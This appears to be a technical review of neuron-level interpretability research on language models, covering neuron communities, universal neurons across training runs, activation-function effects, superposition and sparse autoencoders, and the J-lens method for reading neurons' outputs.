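The third test rules out cases where a community of neurons looks sufficient only because the layer hardly matters for the prompt. In those cases, one can remove almost everything in the layer without changing the prediction, so any community would look sufficient.

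Some communities have easily recognisable functions. After "Ten cards are put into five envelopes so that there", the model predicts "are", but without a community of nine neurons it predicts "is". A community of eight neurons in layers 18 and 19 supports addition.

### Six neurons for the word after "an"

In English, the word after "an" should begin with a vowel sound. Shilov and colleagues found six neurons, in layers 2, 5, 8, 12, 13 and 14, that help the model follow this rule. The intact model predicts "essential" after "Diagnostic services play an", but without the six neurons it predicts "crucial".

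They tested the group on 8,000 prompts ending in "an", chosen without regard to whether the community had passed its tests on them:

| Intervention in the six layers | Median KL divergence |
|---|---|
| Remove the six neurons | 4.99 |
| Remove all neurons except four always-on ones | 3.15 |
| Keep only the six and the four always-on ones | 0.053 |

In the last row, just ten of the 86,016 MLP neurons in the six layers were nearly enough. Removing six random neurons had almost no effect, though removing six other neurons with high attribution scores would be a better control.

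Removing only the six neurons did more damage than removing nearly all the neurons, probably because some of the other neurons in these layers push the model towards the wrong words when the six are missing.

### Why removing any one of the six does little

Shilov and colleagues next tried all 64 possible subsets of the six neurons on 100 prompts, with the four always-on neurons kept and the rest of the six layers still at zero:

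| Neurons of the six that remain | Mean KL divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| All except those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| All except those in layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
| Only the one in layer 14 | 0.68 |
| Only those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| None | 4.56 |

On its own, the neuron in layer 14 produces most of the group's effect, but removing only that neuron changes the result very little. Shilov and colleagues call this redundant voting. The neurons all support the same outcome, with unequal strength, and together they provide more support than the outcome requires.

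A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose that without the six neurons, words with a consonant lead words with a vowel by 4 points, and that each neuron adds 2 points to the vowel side. If these two groups are the only options, the probability of a vowel is 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ), where d is the vowel side's lead:

| Active neurons | Lead of the vowel side | Probability of a vowel |
|---|---|---|
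| 6 | 8 | 99.97% |
| 5 | 6 | 99.8% |
| 3 | 2 | 88% |
| 2 | 0 | 50% |
| 0 | −4 | 1.8% |

The sixth vote adds as many points as each of the others, but it barely changes the probability, which is already close to 100%.

By contrast, in a community that copies a name from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron in layer 23 raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

### How much of the model these communities explain

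Shilov and colleagues found a community that passed all three tests in at least one layer for 10.3% of the new prompts. This fell to 8.7% when they required at least four layers and 3.3% when they required at least twelve. Communities of at most 16 neurons passed all three tests in at least one layer for 6.7% of prompts.

Some of these successes are due to chance, because the method tries many communities on each prompt. To estimate how many, Shilov and colleagues shuffled neurons between communities within each layer and repeated the tests. The shuffled communities still covered about 3% of prompts, compared with about 10% for the real ones in the same experiment. The search therefore clearly finds something real, but the coverage beyond chance is closer to 7% than to 10%.

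"Explained" also has a narrow meaning here. A community that passes in one layer accounts only for what that layer's MLP block contributes to the prediction. The attention blocks and all the other layers work as usual, so this is a much weaker result than a complete explanation of one prediction in ten.

The communities also tend to do fairly simple things. A language model sorted over 5,000 of them by function. The largest class, 42.3% of them, completes common phrases such as "each other". Another 19.5% mostly suppress a particular word, such as "fraction", and only 3.7% retrieve or compute something.

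The true numbers may be higher, because the search can miss a group if its behaviour is rare in the prompts, if the attribution scores are poor, or if its neurons also belong to other groups. Each division of the graph puts a neuron in only one community.

### Templates and final tokens

Arora and colleagues' 200 agreement neurons select the form of a verb, but the rest of the model may already have prepared for a verb. Their measure is the difference between two forms of the same verb, so a neuron that raises "has" and "have" equally does not affect the measure. They also keep the neurons outside the circuit at their average values instead of removing them, and those averages can still carry whatever the test sentences have in common, including the fact that a verb comes next.

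Arora and colleagues also tested the circuit on sentences with the same templates as those they used to find it. The subject is always the second word, as in "The secretaries near the cars". A circuit could do perfectly on such sentences and fail when the subject comes later or when a clause interrupts the sentence in an unfamiliar way. Feucht and colleagues did test new wordings. Zeroing their 28 neurons lowered accuracy on a differently worded weekday question from 95% to 50%. On a question about the month in which a baby is due, which the intact model could hardly answer, accuracy fell only from 19% to 13%.

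Shilov and colleagues score and change neurons only at the last token of a prompt. This suits the "an" rule, which depends on the last word, but not agreement in "The secretaries near the cars", where some of the relevant neurons are active earlier, at "secretaries". For "2+5=", the method can find neurons that combine the numbers at "=", but not the ones that process "2" and "5" where they occur.

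Feucht and colleagues' account has similar gaps before and after the addition. By layer 18, information about August and the number six has already reached the final token in a form that the 28 neurons can add. Their analysis starts at that point and ends with the sum, 14, so it doesn't explain how later layers turn 14 into February.

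## Comparing neurons across training runs, model sizes and designs

Most of the neurons described so far belong to one trained copy of one model. To find out whether neurons in other copies or models have the same roles, researchers match neurons between models by their activations, or count how many neurons of a given kind each model has.

### Similar representations, different neurons

Wu, Belinkov and colleagues (2020), in *Similarity Analysis of Contextual Word Representation Models*, compared hidden-state neurons in versions of ELMo, BERT, XLNet, GPT and GPT-2. They ran every model on the same text and compared each pair of layers, A and B, in three main ways:

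neuron similarity = the highest correlation of a neuron in A with any neuron in B, averaged over A's neurons

mixed similarity = how well a weighted sum of all of B's neurons predicts a neuron in A, averaged over A's neurons

representation similarity (CKA) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

X and Y hold the two layers' activations, with a row for each word, a column for each neuron, and each column's average subtracted. The bars stand for the square root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA is 1 if one layer is a rotated copy of the other.

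Suppose layer A has two uncorrelated neurons, p and q, with equal variance, and layer B's neurons are (p + q)/√2 and (p − q)/√2. The two layers contain the same information, so mixed similarity and CKA are both 1, but neuron similarity is 0.71. If each neuron were spread evenly over 768 neurons in the other layer, neuron similarity would fall to 0.04.

Between real models from different families, neuron similarity was low, CKA was fairly high, and mixed similarity was highest. Wu and colleagues conclude that different architectures can have similar representations but different individual neurons. Such differences between neurons are unsurprising in hidden states, whose axes are arbitrary by design.

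The comparison also can't isolate the effect of architecture, because the families differ in both training text and objective. Wu and colleagues acknowledge the problem with training text. The best evidence for a direct effect of architecture comes from untrained models with random weights, among which two GPT-2 models were still more similar to each other by CKA than to XLNet models.

### The same model trained five times

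Before blaming architecture for a difference between neurons, one needs to know how much they differ by chance. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared the MLP neurons of five copies of GPT-2 with the same design and training text but different random seeds. They recorded activations on 100 million tokens. Like Bau and colleagues in their work on translation models, they looked for each neuron's best match in every other copy, but they also subtracted a baseline:

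excess correlation = (highest correlation with any neuron) − (highest correlation with any random combination of neurons), averaged over the four other copies

If a neuron's correlations with its best matches average 0.75 and the baseline is 0.20, its excess correlation is 0.55. Gurnee and colleagues call neurons with an excess correlation above 0.5 universal.

In GPT-2 Medium, only 1,253 of 98,304 neurons passed, compared with 1.26% in Pythia 160M and 4.16% in GPT-2 Small. Chance alone can therefore leave most MLP neurons without a close counterpart, even though they have a privileged basis. It could also explain the mismatch that Wu and colleagues found between BERT and ELMo, without any effect of architecture.

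The exact share of universal neurons means little, because the threshold for counting a neuron as universal is arbitrary. In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) found that 11.3% of neurons in GPT-2 Small were universal with a threshold of 0.4, 5.7% with 0.5 and 2.4% with 0.6.

Matching neurons one to one also misses roles that the copies share but divide differently among their neurons. Suppose one copy has a neuron that responds to three equally common words, and another copy has a separate neuron for each. The best correlation is only about 0.58, so the neuron would probably fail the test, although both copies detect the same words. But the number of universal neurons overstates the number of distinct roles. Gurnee and colleagues found many near-duplicates among them, including 105 that respond to the marker at the beginning of a text.

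### What the recurring neurons respond to

Gurnee and colleagues inspected many of the universal neurons by hand, then wrote several hundred automatic tests to sort them by what activates them:

| Family | Responds to | Typical layers (counting from 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Single token | One word or part of a word | 0 and 1 |
| Previous token | A property of the token before, such as containing a comma | 4 to 6 |
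| Position | The token's place in the text, whatever the token is | 0 to 2 |
| Syntax | Negation, plurals or verb forms, for example | No particular layers |
| Topic or context | Medical text or places in Canada, for example | Not given |

The single-token family includes "alphabet neurons", which respond most to a letter on its own and more weakly to tokens that start with it. For 18 of the 26 letters, at least one such neuron was universal.

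Universal neurons are also active less often than other neurons. Their inputs to the nonlinearity are usually negative and occasionally very high, as expected of a neuron that responds to a single thing. The inputs of other neurons roughly follow a bell curve. These differences support using recurrence to find interpretable neurons, but the families partly reflect which tests the researchers thought to write.

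### What the recurring neurons do to the output

Gurnee and colleagues also sorted neurons by their effect on token scores, using the neurons' output vectors and the unembedding. A prediction neuron raises the scores of a related set of tokens, such as the years from 1700 to 2050, while a suppression neuron lowers the scores of such a set. A partition neuron divides the vocabulary in two, for example by raising the scores of tokens that begin with a space and lowering the scores of those that don't.

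In all five copies of GPT-2 Medium, prediction neurons become more common after the middle of the model, and suppression neurons outnumber them at the very end. Five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters showed largely the same pattern. So the distribution of roles across layers can be stable across seeds and sizes even when few individual neurons match. Gerstner and Schütze found that depletion becomes more common in the last few layers, which fits this pattern.

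Suppression neurons were most active where the next token actually belonged to the set they suppress. Someone reading only the text that activates a year-suppressing neuron might therefore conclude that it predicts years. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that these neurons act when a year is plausible but not certain, and that several prediction and suppression neurons together give a better-calibrated estimate than any one of them.

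Other neurons seem to switch attention heads off. A head's attention weights must add up to 1, so it can't give every token zero weight. But it can put most of its weight on the marker at the beginning of the text, which adds little to the head's output. In GPT-2 Medium, the median head copies about one-nineteenth as much from this marker as from an average token. If a neuron raises the weight on the marker from 0.9 to 0.99, the weight left for other tokens falls from 0.1 to 0.01, and the head contributes about a tenth as much as before.

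Gurnee and colleagues tested one of these neurons by deleting its contribution to the input of a single head in the next layer. When they deleted the neuron's positive activations, the head attended less to the marker and produced a larger output. This is direct causal evidence for the proposed mechanism, though they tested only a few pairs of neurons and heads. They also found the entropy neurons in the same search.

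### Neurons in larger models

In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2024) studied the OPT models, which range from 125 million to 66 billion parameters. OPT uses ReLU, so each neuron's activation is either positive or exactly zero, and they recorded only whether it was positive.

Voita and colleagues found that many neurons were "dead", meaning they did not activate once in over 20 million tokens of varied text. In some layers of the largest model, over 70% were dead. Dead neurons occurred only in the first half of each network and were more common in larger models. Voita and colleagues suggest that early layers deal with a limited number of simple patterns, so a large model has more neurons there than it needs.

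Some of these neurons may respond to something very rare. A neuron that detects a pattern found once in 100 million tokens would have about an 18% chance of being active in a sample of 20 million. Others may stay inactive because of how ReLU works. Once a ReLU neuron is inactive on all the training text, it gets no gradient, so training has little chance of making it active again.

Voita and colleagues also looked for neurons that detect particular tokens. They counted a neuron as a token detector if it was active at least 95% of the time when one of up to five tokens occurred, and if those tokens accounted for at least 95% of its activations. The 66-billion-parameter model had 5,351 token detectors, about 0.2% of its roughly 2.4 million MLP neurons. Together they covered more than 10,000 tokens, because one neuron often detects several forms of a word. Each layer mostly covered tokens that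 the layers below had not. The results for sequences of two and three tokens were similar.

More than 80% of the token detectors have an output vector that points away from the token that activates them. These neurons therefore remove information about the current token while promoting likely next tokens. This makes sense because the residual stream starts with the current token's vector and must end with a prediction of the next token.

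### Neurons that track position

To find positional neurons, Voita and colleagues measured how much a token's position tells us about whether a neuron is active:

I = (1/T) Σ [fₚ log(fₚ / f) + (1 − fₚ) log((1 − fₚ) / (1 − f))], summed over positions p

Here fₚ is how often the neuron is active at position p, f is how often it is active overall, and T is the text length, 2,048. They selected neurons with I above 0.05. With natural logarithms, a neuron that is always active in one half of the text and never in the other scores about 0.69. A neuron active only at the first ten positions scores about 0.03, which is below the threshold even though its activity depends entirely on position.

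In the smaller models, many positional neurons switched on and off at regular intervals. Together, ten such neurons in the second layer of the smallest model covered all the positions, and none was redundant. These oscillating neurons were the most common positional type in models below 6.7 billion parameters but disappeared in larger ones, which relied on broader patterns. Voita and colleagues infer that larger models depend less on exact position.

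Model size may not be the only reason. The OPT models were all trained on about the same amount of text, so the larger ones had far less text per parameter. When Voita and colleagues trained their own 125-million-parameter models, oscillating neurons appeared after 300,000 training batches but not after 50,000 or 150,000. The large OPT models might therefore have developed oscillating neurons with longer training. The same concern applies to these models' dead neurons.

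### Which OPT results carry over to other activation functions

Positional neurons don't depend on ReLU, since Gurnee and colleagues found similar ones in GPT-2, which uses GELU. Dead neurons are harder to compare. GELU and SiLU return small non-zero values for most negative inputs, so the comparison requires a threshold below which a neuron counts as inactive. These functions also let some gradient through, which gives an inactive neuron a better chance of recovering. The 70% figure therefore shouldn't be applied to models such as Llama or Qwen.

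It is also unclear whether early neurons in gated models remove the current token. Gerstner and Schütze found that early depletion neurons were more common in GPT-2 than in gated models. This suggests that the gated design has an effect, but GPT-2 also differs from the gated models in size and training text.

### Changes in design

The OPT model with 350 million parameters breaks the pattern. It has no dead neurons, and its early neurons respond to many more tokens than those of the other models. Size can't easily explain this, because both smaller and larger OPT models follow the pattern. Voita and colleagues point out that this model applies normalisation after each attention and MLP block, whereas the others apply it before. This difference is probably the reason, but the evidence comes from a single trained model.

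Their experiment with position encodings is better controlled. They trained two small models with the same setup, except that one received no information about token positions. That model still developed strong positional neurons, but none that oscillated. The missing position encoding is a likely cause, although the difference could be due to chance because they trained only one pair of models.

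Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, changed the activation function to make neurons easier to interpret. They replaced GELU with SoLU:

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

The softmax turns a layer's inputs into positive shares that add up to 1, with most of the total going to the largest inputs. Each neuron's output is its input multiplied by its share. If four neurons have inputs of 4, 1, 1 and 1, their outputs are about 3.48, 0.04, 0.04 and 0.04. If all four inputs are 1, each output is 0.25. A feature spread over many neurons therefore comes out much weaker than one concentrated in a single neuron, which discourages superposition.

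In blinded tests, the share of neurons for which people could quickly find a plausible interpretation rose from 35% to 60% when Anthropic changed the model's activation function. Anthropic's summary of the paper, *Softmax Linear Units*, reports little to no loss of performance. Because the change was deliberate, this comparison is much stronger evidence that design affects neurons than any comparison between BERT and XLNet.

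The gain may be partly misleading. The SoLU models needed an extra normalisation step to perform well, and this step can scale small activations back up. Elhage and colleagues suspect that some features became harder to find because the model carries them in these small activations.

In 2025, researchers at OpenAI trained small transformers in which nearly all weights are zero, so each neuron connects to only a few others. On simple Python tasks, the circuits they found were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with similar prediction error. In the circuit that closes a string with the right quotation mark, for example, one neuron detects quotation marks and another distinguishes single from double ones. An attention head then copies the type of mark to the end of the string.

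Making these models clearer also makes them perform worse at a given size, and the researchers had difficulty scaling them beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. The models show that architecture can make neurons easier to understand, but not that ordinary models contain equally simple circuits.

### Neurons during training

Nandan and colleagues tracked the universal neurons in five copies of GPT-2 Small from 100,000 to 300,000 training steps. Over 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at a later one, and the share was over 90% in the last two layers.

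Nandan and colleagues also report that zeroing the universal neurons changed GPT-2 Small's predictions substantially, while zeroing all the others, about 94% of its MLP neurons, changed them very little. It is difficult to believe that the model depends so little on most of its MLP neurons, so the result needs checking before it can support the claim that universal neurons are the model's core components.

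Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, tracked subject-verb agreement in Pythia 1B and ten copies of Pythia 410M. They ranked neurons at the subject with RelP and counted how many they needed to control at least half of the agreement effect. The neurons had to meet this threshold both when fixed at their averages and when given values from a sentence with the opposite grammatical number.

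The models learned agreement within the first 2% of training. By step 2,000 of 143,000, the median accuracy of the smaller models was 96.9%, slightly higher than at the end. The number of neurons needed generally kept falling until about halfway through training, though not steadily. In Pythia 1B it was 42 at step 8,000, 21 at step 18,000 and 41 at step 50,000. The core of this group was fairly stable, and 18 of the 21 neurons needed at step 18,000 were still in it at the end.

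The attention heads changed more. In Pythia 1B, two heads in the last layer carried the subject's grammatical number early in training, but a head in layer 13 later became the most important. None of the 11 models had the same top three heads at step 2,000 and at the end of training.

Yao and colleagues combined attribution with manual selection to reduce the final circuit in Pythia 1B to 18 neurons and one head. Fixing these at their averages removed 78% of the model's preference for the right verb form. The circuit also worked on Wikipedia sentences (73%) but failed on templates with an added adverb. Its ten subject neurons are all active on plural nouns and respond to singular nouns much as they do to words that aren't nouns. The LSTM that Lakretz and colleagues studied had separate units for singular and plural. Only one trained model of each design has been examined this closely, so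 the difference could be due to architecture, size, data or chance.

### Concept profiles over two trillion tokens

Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, followed a much larger set of neurons in OpenCoder-1.5B, a gated model for writing code. For each of 169 Python constructs, such as the "for" loop, Wilam generated prompts that contain the construct and others that contain the same word in a different role, for instance in a comment. Each neuron then gets a score:

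score = average z with the construct − average z with the word in another role

Here z is the neuron's activation measured in standard deviations from its average at similar positions in ordinary code. The 5% of neurons with the highest scores, 7,373 out of 147,456, are the construct's carriers.

For 16 constructs, the grammar fixes or strongly constrains a later token, such as the colon after "for x in y". Wilam set the carriers to zero and measured how much more the loss at these tokens rose than when zeroing random sets of the same size:

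| Training tokens so far | Median extra loss | 95% interval | Constructs with a larger effect than the random average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 0.06 nats | 0.02 to 0.14 | 12 of 16 |
| 84 billion | 0.25 nats | 0.03 to 0.66 | 14 of 16 |
| 2,034 billion | 0.40 nats | 0.10 to 0.70 | 14 of 16 |

An extra loss of 0.40 nats multiplies the correct token's probability by 0.67, and an extra 0.06 nats multiplies it by 0.94. The model therefore came to depend more on its current carriers, although its loss at these tokens mostly stopped improving after 84 billion tokens. The evidence is less clear for individual constructs, since at the end the carriers of only eight of the 16 did more damage than every random set.

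Comparing the carriers with random neurons also favors the carriers, because Wilam chose them for their high activations at the construct, so setting them to zero probably changes more. This is unlikely to explain why the effect grew, because the raw activation in response to a construct fell during training in 148 of 169 cases.

The carriers change from one checkpoint to the next. In *Representational drift in a code model*, Wilam (2026) reports that the sets were still changing at the last checkpoint for all 169 constructs. Only 14% of the carriers at 84 billion tokens were still carriers at the end, and by then removing the old set had no clearly greater effect than removing random neurons. Neurons that left a set came back 57% of the time, compared with 17% for matched neurons. Wilam suggests that many different sets of neurons can do the same job and that training keeps moving among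 them.

Nandan, Yao and their colleagues found more stability, but they tracked different neurons. Nandan and colleagues selected neurons that already had close counterparts in other copies, and Yao and colleagues followed a few dozen with large effects. A set of 7,373 includes many neurons that each have little effect and are easier to replace. But the top 1% of neurons changed at a similar rate, so the cut-off doesn't fully explain the difference.

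The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, may also affect how quickly a construct's carriers change. OpenCoder's learning rate stayed constant through the main run. In a side branch where it fell, the carriers of all 169 constructs changed more slowly, but the training text changed at the same time, so the experiment can't separate the two causes.

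## Whether single neurons are the right unit of analysis

Wilam's code model continued to handle Python constructs while the neurons most closely associated with them kept changing. If a function can move between neurons that easily, single neurons may not be the natural parts of a network. Since about 2022, many interpretability researchers have doubted that neurons are the right unit for a different reason, superposition, and have studied sparse autoencoder (SAE) features instead. In late 2026, researchers at Goodfire and in Anthropic's fellowship programme argued that the field had abandoned neurons too early.

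### How a network can store five features in two numbers

Elhage, Hume and colleagues illustrated superposition in 2022 with a toy model. It compresses a list x of feature values into a shorter list h and then tries to recover the original:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Training minimises the squared differences between x and x′, with more weight on important features. Suppose there are five features and h has only two entries. If the features are usually present, the trained model gives the two most important ones perpendicular directions and drops the other three. If the features are usually absent, it represents all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon.

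Neighbouring directions in the pentagon are 72° apart. A feature with a value of 1 therefore also produces cos 72°, or about 0.31, in each of its two neighbours. A bias of −0.31 cancels this, as long as only one feature is present:

| Features present | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 4 | Output 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

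In the second row, the output includes feature 2, which is absent, and omits both features that are present. But two or more features coincide in only about 2% of cases if each is present 5% of the time, compared with 81% if each is present half the time.

Most topics, names and phrases are rare in ordinary text, so a language model can gain a lot from superposition, which means packing more features into a layer than it has neurons. *We have strong evidence that interesting semantic features exist in superposition*, a forum discussion, includes the argument that a network with sparse features and enough training would be inefficient without some superposition. On this view, it is surprising that single neurons are ever meaningful.

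The toy model shows that superposition can happen, but Elhage and colleagues chose the features and made them rare, so it doesn't show that superposition happens in language models. Superposition also isn't the only explanation for neurons with several apparent meanings. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives three others, including features that a network represents nonlinearly.

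Some of the most direct evidence for superposition in language models comes from neurons in Pythia that respond to word pairs. Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons that each respond to several phrases, but whose summed activations single out "social security". However, they did not show that a later neuron uses this sum.

### Ratings of neurons and SAE features

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues compared neurons with SAE features in a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. An annotator rated both on a 14-point rubric without knowing which was which. The median SAE feature scored 12, while the median neuron scored 0, meaning that the annotator couldn't form any hypothesis about it.

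The gap is large, but a one-layer model is a poor place to look for clean neurons, because its only MLP block has to do everything that can be spread across several blocks in a deeper model. But OpenAI's automatic descriptions of neurons in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, also scored badly.

An SAE only approximates the activations it rewrites, and the errors can make the model much worse at predicting text. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that a language model with one of the best SAEs of the time inserted into a single layer usually predicts text no better than one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Researchers who study circuits of SAE features have to insert several SAEs at once, which could make the predictions even worse.

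Bushnaq suggests that many people missed the problem because papers reported the rise in loss on a linear scale. A rise from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0, since the last improvements in loss take far more compute than the first.

Being able to interpret a dictionary's features also doesn't prove that the model learned them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists SAEs among the methods that can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The features depend, too, on the dictionary's size, which researchers choose. In Bricken and colleagues' experiments, features in a small dictionary split into several narrower ones in a larger dictionary, so there was no obvious way to decide which set the model had learned.

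These faults weaken the reason for preferring SAE features to neurons, though they don't make neurons any easier to interpret. Arora and colleagues found that circuits of neurons can be about as small as circuits of SAE features, which weakens that reason further.

### Cammarata's alternative to superposition

In 2019, Nick Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in the image classifier InceptionV1 in which a car detector seemed to spread its information over several dog neurons. They assumed that later neurons recovered it, and the circuit became the standard example of superposition. Cammarata now rejects the view he helped establish, arguing in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that nothing in the network uses that combination of dog neurons. He also knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

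A famous neuron in InceptionV1 responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a V shape that both share.

He instead proposes a process he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron first learns to detect one thing during training, then related things, and can then extend to things related to those. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might call "iy" and "do it yourself" unrelated.

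If superposition is right, a smaller network should represent unrelated things with the same neuron, whereas Cammarata expects it to use broader categories. To test this, he trained versions of InceptionV1 with newer architectural improvements, across a 300-fold range of sizes. In smaller versions, one neuron responded to many kinds of car, while in larger ones separate neurons responded to specific cars. With no change in size or training data, the improvements also raised the share of easily interpretable neurons in the last layer from almost none to at least 99%.

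Like the SoLU experiment, this is good evidence that architecture affects how readable neurons are. It is less informative about language models, which must represent many more rare things than an image classifier does. In AlexNet, an older image classifier, however, *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that explanations based on neurons were less complete and harder to understand than those based on principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. This suggests that AlexNet spreads information over many neurons, but it isn't evidence of superposition, because a layer can't have more principal components than neurons.

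For language models, Cammarata reports preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B. He estimates that about 90% of poles do one main job, often with minor offshoots, and about 7% do two related jobs. He does not yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%. He treats these figures as a rough guide because they depend on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation can be and still count.

These figures are also for individual poles rather than whole neurons, so a neuron whose positive pole responds to one thing and whose negative pole responds to something unrelated counts as two poles with one job each. If 90% of poles have one job and a neuron's two poles are independent, only 81% of neurons have one job at each pole.

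### Strong activations and modes

Tigges and colleagues, including Cammarata, published a more systematic study in November 2026. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer has many small MLP blocks, called experts, instead of one large block. A router sends each token to a few of these experts, and every token also passes through one shared expert.

The experts that the router chooses for a token have 4,096 neurons in each layer. Tigges and colleagues kept the 320 strongest activations and set the other 92.2% to zero, in every layer and for every token. The loss rose by only 2.9%.

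They then asked how many different jobs a neuron's strong activations do. Researchers usually answer this by reading the texts and judging whether they look related. Tigges and colleagues looked at how the rest of the network uses the neuron:

1. Take an occasion on which the neuron is strongly active, and trace which earlier neurons caused this and which later neurons use the result. They call this a subcircuit.
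2. Repeat this for many occasions.
3. Group similar subcircuits together. Each group is a "mode" of the neuron.

Suppose a neuron is active on "bank" in texts about loans and in texts about rivers. If the same earlier neurons activate it and it affects the same later neurons in both cases, it has one mode, which perhaps detects the word itself. If money-related neurons are involved in one case and water-related neurons in the other, it has two modes.

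Most neurons had a single mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. Others had a few modes, and Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic, such as a neuron for "Colorado" with a rare mode for "Tornado".

The number of modes depends on how similar two subcircuits must be to count as one, so a count of one mode depends partly on judgement. A low number would also mean little if arbitrary directions had equally few modes. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that people saw patterns in random directions in BERT about as often as in neurons. Tigges and colleagues therefore include random directions as baselines, which is the most important comparison for judging whether neurons are special.

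### Can a description predict a neuron?

Tigges and colleagues tested their AI agents' descriptions of neurons in several ways. In the detection test, a judge model used a neuron's description to distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text, with 95% accuracy.

Judging whether a neuron is active in a passage is fairly easy when the passages are random text. For a neuron that detects the Titanic, a judge could do well by answering yes for any passage about ships. Telling passages about the Titanic from passages about the Lusitania would be harder. A false positive rate of 5% also matters more for neurons that are rarely active. If a neuron is active in one passage in 1,000 and the judge wrongly answers yes for 5% of the others, there are about 50 false alarms for every correct detection.

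The simulation test was more demanding. Tigges and colleagues switched off a neuron, which damaged the model's predictions, and then replaced its strong activations with ones that a model had predicted from the description. This reversed 73% of the damage that the test could restore. For example, if removing a neuron raises the loss by 0.010 and at most 0.008 of this is restorable, reversing 73% would lower the loss by about 0.006. This is much better evidence than a correlation between real and simulated activations, because errors in the simulation reduce the score only to the extent that they affect the model's predictions.

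Text written from the descriptions could also activate neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. A description would probably fail this test if it named only something that tends to occur alongside the neuron's real trigger. Passing doesn't show that the description covers everything the neuron responds to, since text that fits only one of those things may be enough.

### The J-lens

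In two posts, fellows at Anthropic judge a neuron by what it adds to the residual stream as well as by what activates it. Multiplying a neuron's output vector by the unembedding is an unreliable way to interpret the vector in early layers, so they use another method.

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, takes the later layers into account. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced it to find the concepts that a model is ready to put into words. Elie, in *J-space, open models*, describes the measurement as nudging the residual stream at one layer and recording how the final layer moves. Averaged over many tokens and texts, the responses form a matrix:

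J = average of ∂(final residual vector) / ∂(residual vector at the chosen layer)

For a word with unembedding vector w and a neuron with output vector o, the two readings are:

ordinary reading = w · o

J-lens reading = w · (Jo)

Suppose the residual stream has only two dimensions. A neuron writes o = (1, 0), and the word "tea" has the vector w = (0, 1). The ordinary reading is 0, so the neuron seems unrelated to tea. But if later layers usually turn (1, 0) into (0.2, 0.9), the J-lens reading is 0.9.

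Because J is an average, it can misrepresent what a neuron does in an unusual context. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, also point out that some tokens contribute very noisy gradients. Their J++ lens groups similar activations, computes a separate matrix for each group, and combines the matrices, mostly discarding the groups with poor readings. It revealed the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than the original lens.

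### Judging neurons by their output

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, use the J-lens to answer three objections to studying neurons.

The best-known objection to analyzing single neurons is that they respond to unrelated inputs. Shone and Dunlap reply with the example of neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is active when the model has to name either the password-cracking tool John the Ripper or the author of the fourth Gospel. The topics are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron promotes "John". Choi and colleagues' automatic description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention "John".

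The neuron also shows why poles matter. Its gate is open only when its activation is negative, so it promotes "John" by subtracting its output vector.

A neuron could still mix unrelated concepts in its output if its vector promoted unrelated words together, such as "John" and "carburettor". Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled.

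This is evidence against one form of superposition, in which each neuron adds a few unrelated concepts and other neurons cancel the unwanted ones. It is weaker evidence against a form in which each concept is spread over hundreds of neurons, because a single neuron would then contribute too little of any one concept for it to stand out in a list of words. The J-lens is also better suited to neurons that promote words. An entropy neuron, which only makes the model less confident, has a clear role that a list of words would not reveal.

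Another objection is that layers may represent the same concept in different ways, so that a neuron in layer 5 can't be compared with one in layer 20. Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that they kept roughly the same meaning in most of them. This result is plausible, since all layers share one residual stream and benefit from using the same directions in it.

The last objection is that models spread facts over many neurons. Shone and Dunlap agree that researchers usually have to change many neurons before a model gets a fact wrong. But these neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so Shone and Dunlap conclude that a fact can be spread over many neurons and still be readable. This would also help explain why the search for a few "knowledge neurons" per fact had mixed results.

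### Neurons as detectors and steering vectors

If neurons are meaningful units, they should also be useful. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tested them as replacements for tools that need training. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons without labelled examples, using their descriptions, the passages that most activated them, and their J-lens readings.

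| Use | How the neurons did |
|---|---|
| Detecting harmful text | Generally better than searching by keywords or similarity, usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples |
| Steering the model's behaviour | About as well as trained methods |

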